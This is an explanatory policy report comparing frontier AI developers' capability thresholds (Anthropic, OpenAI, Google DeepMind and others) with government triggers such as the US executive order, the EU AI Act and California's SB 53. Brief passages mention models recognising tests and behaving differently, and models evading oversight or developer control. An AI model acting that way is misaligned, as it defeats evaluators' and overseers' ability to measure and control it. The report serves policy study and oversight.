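# Matching AI developers' capability thresholds to government escalation triggers

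## What developers' thresholds and government triggers are

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A government trigger is a condition in a law or order that, when met, imposes a duty, activates a power or starts a review concerning a model or an incident. Developers and governments mostly drew up their thresholds and triggers separately and measure them in different ways, so a model can cross a threshold when the matching trigger has not been met or does not exist, and vice versa.

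In biology, for example, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, that it was treating the model as having "CB-1" capabilities. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two slightly older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The next level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 falls short of it. Because it was treating Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model, Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

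Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, US agencies review new models by assessing their cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026). Findings about biology play no part in this review. Opus 5.5 may well be a covered model because of its hacking skill, and laws based on training compute may apply to it because of its size, but neither would be a response to Anthropic's biology finding. As far as the order is concerned, only Anthropic acts on that finding. It ran the tests, interpreted the results, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough. OpenAI was in a similar position in April, when it restricted access to its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind over biosecurity worries, according to R&D World's *Why Washington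 wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

### Where if-then commitments came from

Anthropic's handling of Opus 5.5 follows a pattern known as an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with release or further development delayed if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea in 2023, wrote an introduction to it in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His worked example starts from a "tripwire", a capability that calls for costly safeguards. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained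 model) where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The storage condition matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

If-then commitments are politically appealing partly because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can both support them. People who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, and people who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than some testing. But the commitments depend on developers knowing when a model has reached the threshold. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which is out of the question. Developers mostly use much easier tests instead, such as questions about biology.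 A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show how close a model is or whether it has already crossed it. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and add safeguards when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks for their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It also found that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, and that no standardised external audit exists.

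In their early frameworks, companies did not explain how they had chosen their thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) proposed some criteria in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of causing harm and to a risk that cheap, quick measures would not remove. The risk should carry either a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model does well on this test, no practical test could show that it lacks the capability, so the developer should arguably act as if the model has it.

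Karnofsky wanted regulators to be able to enforce such commitments too, and described company adoption as a way to test them first. Governments have since written some of these practices into law, as later sections describe.

### The six parts of a threshold or trigger

A company's threshold appears in a corporate policy and a government's trigger in a statute or order, but a reader can compare them by breaking each into the same six parts: the concern (the harm to be prevented), the indicator (the measurable quantity that stands in for that harm), the level that prompts action, who measures, who decides, and the response with its deadline. Here are the two rules from the Opus 5.5 case.

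| Part | Anthropic's CB-1 threshold | US "covered frontier model" designation |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A person with basic technical training makes a known chemical or biological weapon | Advanced cyber capabilities that bear on national security |
| Indicator | Results across Anthropic's biology evaluations | Results on a classified benchmark |
| Level | The model could "meaningfully help" such a person | Not public |
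| Who measures | Anthropic | A group of federal agencies that the NSA leads |
| Who decides | Anthropic | The Director of the NSA |
| Response and deadline | Expanded biological safeguards, in place at release | Developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners (voluntary) |

The two rules differ in every row. The rows about people can matter as much as the level, though most comparisons of AI rules focus on the level because it is often a number.

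A developer meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, roughly, when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have otherwise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The nonprofit evaluator METR then examined a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". On November 9 Anthropic published its assessment that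 its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, based on what it expects from future models.

As Zinner points out, the two November statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Still, the answer to whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold depends on who measured, when, and whether forecasts count. A good reason to count forecasts is that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is over, so a decision that waits for the trend comes late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and in this case Anthropic had METR withhold some of them from its public assessment.

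### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds also differ in the type of quantity they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes four kinds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A government might require a review of any model above 10^26 operations. Such a rule is easy to apply, and for years models trained with more compute tended to be more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers in the US, the EU, the UK and China were largely relying on this link, and specifically on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But developers were already improving models in other ways too. By December 2026 a 10^26 threshold would have worked badly,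 because most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less compute, some far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed a related indicator, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to the IT之家 report, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability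 index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the stronger model through. Compute rules can also err in the other direction, by sending evaluators large models that are harmless. The Forum advises using compute at best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds, such as CB-1, specify something that a model can do. Most developers use them. Capability is closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk, but the Forum warns that these thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release. Capability tests can also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined 78 hacking exercises, along with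 211 software tasks from METR, and found that tasks which take a human longer also take a model more tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). An evaluator who caps the number of tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the ones most likely to show that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that tests below the threshold might exceed it with a higher cap.

Risk thresholds set a limit on the estimated harm itself. Aviation regulators do this when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI, the natural quantity is expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success, summed over the ways harm can happen. As an invented example, 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, give an expected harm of $200 million a year. If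 a model raises the chance to 1 in 200, the expected harm rises to $1 billion a year, and a regulator with a limit of $500 million would step in. Risk thresholds measure what a government wants to know more directly than any other kind of threshold. But nobody has good data on the attempts or the chances, and an estimate of either that is ten times too low makes the result ten times too low. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks rarely contain explicit numerical risk limits, and even Karnofsky's criteria, which give a dollar figure for the damage, describe the likelihood only with an adjective.

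Outcome thresholds start with a list of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them. The developer then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Meta took this approach in its February 2025 framework. The Forum likes the scenarios' durability and mentions no drawback, but the word "uniquely" creates one. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same scenario, the next developer's model does not uniquely enable it, so two equally dangerous models can fall on different sides of the threshold because of their release dates.

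### What consistency means

Two triggers are consistent when the same facts about a model lead to compatible responses, even if the triggers use different levels or indicators. Suppose a law requires a developer to notify an agency when a model scores 40% on some test, and the developer's own framework stops release at 60%. The gap is deliberate and gives officials time to investigate before the developer has to stop release. OpenAI's original framework included similar steps within a single document. The company would not deploy a model whose risk it rated above "medium" after safeguards, and would not develop one further if the rating was above "high".

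If the two numbers are swapped, the developer halts release at 40% and the agency hears nothing until 60%. Between those points, a model that its own maker considers too dangerous to release sits on the company's servers, where someone might steal it, and no official knows. Each rule may be reasonable alone, but the responses come in the wrong order. Something similar can happen without numeric thresholds. The timing of the US federal review is set by counting back from a model's release to trusted partners, but the danger in automated AI research comes from what a developer does with a model internally, possibly well before any release.

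Developers' and governments' responses can also conflict. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, mentions that in the summer of 2026 the US government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Anthropic had presumably cleared those models for use under its own framework.

The remaining kind of inconsistency is a gap, where a response is warranted but no rule provides for one. The federal order doesn't cover the biology finding for Opus 5.5, though Anthropic's own safeguards partly do. Models with downloadable weights may be a worse case. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that such models from US companies are exempt from the federal review, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. How much this matters today depends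 on how capable those models are. In June, R&D World placed the cheap open-weight models below the government's cyber line "for now".

A developer and a government can set matching triggers that are both too high, in which case nobody responds to a dangerous model. Checking whether triggers match also requires knowing roughly where both lines are, which is difficult in the US because the White House does not plan to publish its review framework. A Semafor columnist defends some of this secrecy in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, arguing that the review gives the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy in effect replies that export control officials have handled the same tension for decades by publishing the threshold, such as the bit length of an encryption key, and keeping their assessment methods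 classified. That would be enough for matching triggers, because a developer needs to know which side of the line its model is on and what happens next, and it can know both without seeing the test.

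## Listing what each developer's thresholds say

An inventory of developers' thresholds has a row for each threshold and a column for each part described above, from the concern to the response. Filling it in is mostly careful reading, but it is easy to read an outdated version by mistake. Anthropic alone published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and the best-known comparisons quote older ones.

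### Versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. In November, METR's online index, *Published company policies*, still listed that version as the latest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 17. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, at version 2 from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the company was still applying it in August.

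METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the broadest comparison, quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses version 3.0 of both. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.1, but the version matters a lot for Anthropic. METR lists cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic covers and quotes a threshold about helping "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons, but version 3.4 contains neither.

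The *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a side-by-side comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to July 2025 and xAI's framework to August 2025. But the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists both companies among those that had published and updated fuller frameworks. Anyone who takes wording for Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon from a 2025 comparison should first check it against the company's own website.

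### The three main frameworks side by side

The table below lists thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research from the three developers whose thresholds researchers compare most often. OpenAI's wording is taken from METR and from Anterola and colleagues, who reproduce it. For automated research, the table gives OpenAI's general definitions of its two levels, High and Critical.

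ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a package of safeguards that includes classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests), exemptions for trusted users and protection against theft of the model's weights. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, in which higher-numbered levels protect against more capable thieves. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a deployment is safe enough.

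| Concern | Developer and level | Wording | Kind | Compared with | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Anthropic | No threshold in version 3.4 | None | None | None | None |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Capability | Not stated | Safeguards before release, security controls during development | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models |
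| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and builds working exploits in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or plans and runs novel attacks | Capability | Not stated | Safeguards during development too | As above |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind, level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm | A world without generative AI | Security level 2+; safety case before outside release | "Appropriate governance function" |
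| Biology | Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Capability, as uplift | Not stated | ASL-3 protections or better | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Biology | Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | Capability | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | ASL-3 protections over more uses; warnings to policymakers | As above |
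| Biology | OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons | Capability, as uplift | Tools available in 2021 | As for cyber, High | As for cyber |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Expert can develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model completes the whole process alone | Capability | Not stated | As for cyber, Critical | As for cyber |
| Biology | Google DeepMind, level 1 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, adding severe expected harm | Added harm | A world without generative AI | As for cyber | As for cyber |
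| AI research | Anthropic | Replaces its entire research staff, or "double the rate of progress" | Capability, or observed or expected pace | Its own staff; progress without much AI help | Security research, internal monitoring, alignment tests, Risk Reports with outside review | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| AI research | OpenAI, High and Critical | "existing risk vectors" grow significantly (High); a "qualitatively new threat vector" (Critical) | Capability | Existing risks | As for cyber | As for cyber |
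| AI research | Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Observed pace | Historical rates | Security level 3; safety case for outside and high-risk internal use | "Appropriate governance function" |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on AI | Capability | Human teams at similar cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it; safety case as above | As above |

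OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm the model would add. A model that can attack a reasonably well-defended company network from start to finish without help reaches OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate the expected harm and subtract the harm attackers would have done anyway. If defenders could use the same model to fix the vulnerabilities first, the added harm might stay below the severe scale. So, as Anterola and colleagues point out, a model can be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They still think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, and a later section follows their conversion of both into expected harm.

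OpenAI's Critical cyber level has no counterpart at the other two companies. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Google DeepMind has one cyber level and requires safeguards against misuse only when a model becomes available to outside users, although it secures the weights earlier. A government that waits for a developer to declare a level like "Critical" might therefore get that declaration from OpenAI but never get one for an equally capable model from another company.

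The baselines differ most in biology. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has every tool available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, which is nearly the same. Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons and gives none for known ones. Someone with a 2023 chatbot can already do more than someone with a 2021 search engine, so a new model should show somewhat less uplift against Anthropic's baseline. All three baselines have the advantage of being fixed. If a developer compared each model only with last year's, its models could become dangerous through many small improvements without any one comparison showing a large gain.

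For automated research, much depends on how faster progress is defined. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, a 9-fold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold gives no number. Its automation threshold is also ambiguous, because a model that can automate the work of "any team" might be able to replace whichever team one picks, or only some particular team. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by setting its threshold at automating the work of its whole research staff, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

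Anthropic identifies two offices that a government official could call: the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Google DeepMind doesn't name its "appropriate governance function". It does "aim" to share information with governments if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The clause doesn't call for any notice if Google considers the risk mitigated.

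### Does Anthropic have a cyber threshold?

Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a concern but put off deciding on a threshold and safeguards. It dropped the category in version 3.0 without having decided on either. Version 3.4 has rows for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, so the finding still holds for that policy.

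However, Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers. It also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the main policy's thresholds included in version 2.2 but not in version 3.4. Anthropic also considers cyber skill when making release decisions. It left a wider safety margin in the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. The accurate inventory entry is therefore "none in the main policy, tiers in the compliance framework".

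The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) says that every member has published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting thresholds for these threats can be difficult. Anthropic is a member, but the first claim is true of it today only if the compliance framework counts.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, with risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The manipulation tier is surprising because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework a year earlier. An inventory therefore needs separate rows for each company's voluntary and compliance documents. A regulator may care more about the compliance document, but OpenAI keeps the practices that go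 beyond the law in the voluntary one.

### The other frameworks, and how outsiders score them

The Meta framework that METR quotes covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons but not automated research. Meta promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. Its test, which has the drawback described earlier, is whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Amazon has thresholds for all three concerns and promises safeguards once a model crosses one. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which should make its thresholds easier to check than most, but it says that it "may utilize" them.

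Microsoft rates models as Low, Medium, High or Critical, but its labels do not mean the same things as OpenAI's. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical level covers novel weapons and full automation, so the same model would probably be only High under OpenAI's definitions. An inventory that lists only the labels, without their wording, would hide this difference.

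METR examined twelve published policies in December 2025 and counted which of nine elements each one contains.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
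| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |

All twelve developers explain how they may change their policy, but only seven plan to test models in a way that avoids underestimating their capabilities, and a threshold means little without such tests. The counts show only whether a policy includes an element, however weak, and some entries are out of date. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development based on version 2.2 of its policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, described below.

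METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. They belong in the inventory as empty rows because they have no published thresholds to match to a government trigger.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks for quality. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Because companies already use these practices, the immaturity of the science can't fully explain the low scores. The evaluation also found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the newer frameworks in July 2026 and concluded that they still "have weak teeth".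 Some lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

### How thresholds change

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to track over time because its changelog goes back to 2023. In the first version, a model able to replicate itself and adapt without human help would have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads only to further testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities in question did not require the stronger safeguards.

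OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced, though he accepted that society would have to provide part of the response to persuasive AI.

A threshold's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. In February 2026 Anthropic's threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take this as doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic (2026) specified the pace of progress. In July the company revised the threshold again to require that overall progress speed up. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring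 it back to normal, the threshold is not met, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. That argument is fair, but the company made the change only weeks before its August Risk Report, in which it had to apply the threshold to its own models.

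The wording of Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, has changed little since 2025, except that it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The company still cannot tell for certain whether its models have crossed it. In its September document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. It added that it may spend less time on the question once the matching safeguards are in place. This is sensible for the company, since the answer would not change what it does, but it doesn't help an official who needs a yes or no. Anthropic is firmer in the document's summary, where it judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 capabilities. If a law took effect when a developer determines that a model has crossed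 its biological threshold, lawyers could argue about which of these passages counts as the determination.

Some changes make frameworks stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, identifies two in the April 2026 version. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks and introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which call for a proportionate response when a risk is significant but not yet severe. One level covers weapons. Another applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

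Google DeepMind also has "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The framework gives no values for them. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, and the company considers the risk acceptable, it may move the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't see the threshold that first prompts the company to act, and the company can change it without changing the published wording.

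### The case for flexibility, and the reply

Developers have practical reasons for leaving room to adjust. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or be far stricter than the danger warrants. It also argued that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often at the expense of quality. The same revision dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer, because nobody could justify the number. Microsoft, as METR quotes it, prefers qualitative thresholds because the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving".

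Critics reply that this much flexibility leaves little to rely on. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anterola and colleagues worry that if outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weaker one while claiming to be as safe as its rivals, who then feel pressure to weaken theirs. Governments face a more direct problem, because an official who ties a response to a developer's threshold lets the developer decide when the response begins, and the developer can reword the threshold as its models approach it.

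The developers' argument is much stronger for tests than for levels. A benchmark chosen in 2023 would be nearly useless on the models of 2026, and a company can replace it without changing how much danger it accepts, but rewording a level can change that. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences, so officials can see what changed, though possibly not before the change takes effect. The company also grants part of the critics' case. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and which arguments are good enough.

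### Clauses that depend on rivals

A marginal-risk clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what other developers have already released. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection for its model weights if that matches the security of similar models elsewhere. For automated research, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models as a factor in deployment safeguards, but the clause on weights still applies.

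This reasoning has some force, because holding back a second dangerous model prevents little harm if one is already public, and the cautious company loses customers and influence. But if several companies reason this way, the response to crossing a threshold can weaken across the industry to the standard of the least careful company, even though the thresholds stay the same. For example, developer A releases a capable model with weak safeguards, developer B cites A's model and relaxes its own safeguards, and then C cites both. B also relies on its own assessment of a competitor's product, and it gains commercially if it finds that product dangerous and poorly protected.

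Anthropic attaches conditions to such arguments. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by the risk others already impose, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic has a clear lead in "highly capable" models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if necessary. Outside these situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

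"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the commitments to delay depend on the same disputed measurement that Anthropic revised in July. They also require Anthropic to know how far along its competitors are and how good their safeguards are, which the company admits it will often have to guess.

An inventory should list these clauses in the response column, next to the safeguards they can weaken. Google DeepMind's cyber entry would then read "Security level 2+, or less if similar models elsewhere have less". To work out what the company will do on a given day, an official needs to know what the model can do and what competitors have released by then.

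## Listing what makes governments act on a model

Developers' thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Governments more often look at how much computing went into it, then leave the developer to define which capabilities are dangerous. The government inventory uses the same six parts as the developer one, plus a column for legal force, because several of the best-known triggers are voluntary for developers. All the triggers listed concern the model itself, unlike incident-reporting duties, which start only after something has gone wrong.

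| Trigger | Force | Concern | Indicator and level | Who measures | Who decides | Response and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Binding | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Over 10^25 training operations, or designation | Developer | European Commission | Notice within two weeks; risk assessment and safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice, risk tiers | Voluntary route to compliance | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Tiers that the developer defines | Developer | Developer | Safeguards planned for each tier |
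| California, SB 53 | Binding | Catastrophic risk | Over 10^26 operations; main duties also need revenue over $500 million | Developer | Developer; the attorney general enforces | Published framework; report at release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | Over 10^26 operations | Developer | Developer; a state office oversees | Much as in California |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Advanced cyber capabilities | Classified | Agencies led by the NSA | Director of the NSA | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners |
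| UK testing | Voluntary | Mainly security risks | No fixed level | AI Security Institute | Developer | Tests before or after release |
| Chinese frontier framework | Voluntary, not a government rule | Cyber, biology, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow and red lines | Developer | Developer | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Binding | Content and public opinion | Public service able to influence opinion | Provider | Cyberspace regulator | Security assessment and filing |

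### The EU's compute line and the tiers behind it

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish in advance, so the Act presumes it for any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing long ahead, the Commission can receive notice before training ends, earlier than any test of the model's abilities could prompt it.

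The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so the Act lets a developer argue that its model is an exception and lets the Commission designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. Once a model is in the category, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply, and it can demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

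The Act does not specify a level of biology or hacking skill at which a model needs a particular safeguard. Developers set those levels themselves, usually by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that offers one accepted way to meet the Act's duties. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, signatories commit to defining tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though signatories may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached.

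The requirement for an unreached tier stops a developer from running out of thresholds. OpenAI's main framework has nothing above Critical for cyberattacks, so if Astra is Critical, the company needs a higher tier somewhere in its compliance documents. Making tiers measurable may be harder, because one worded like CB-1 would presumably leave the Commission with the same uncertainty Anthropic has described. Signatories can also set different tiers for the same harm, so an official has to look up the actual level for each company.

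### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, takes a similar approach but sets its compute threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that, according to the passage METR quotes, describes "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer again chooses the thresholds. These companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The requirement to send summaries is one of the few that could apply to automated AI research before release.

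SB 53 is more specific about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The cyber wording is narrower than OpenAI's High threshold, which requires that a model remove a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations. If a criminal gang uses a model to write exploits but directs every attack itself, the model may meet OpenAI's threshold, but the attacks may not fit California's definition because humans oversaw them.

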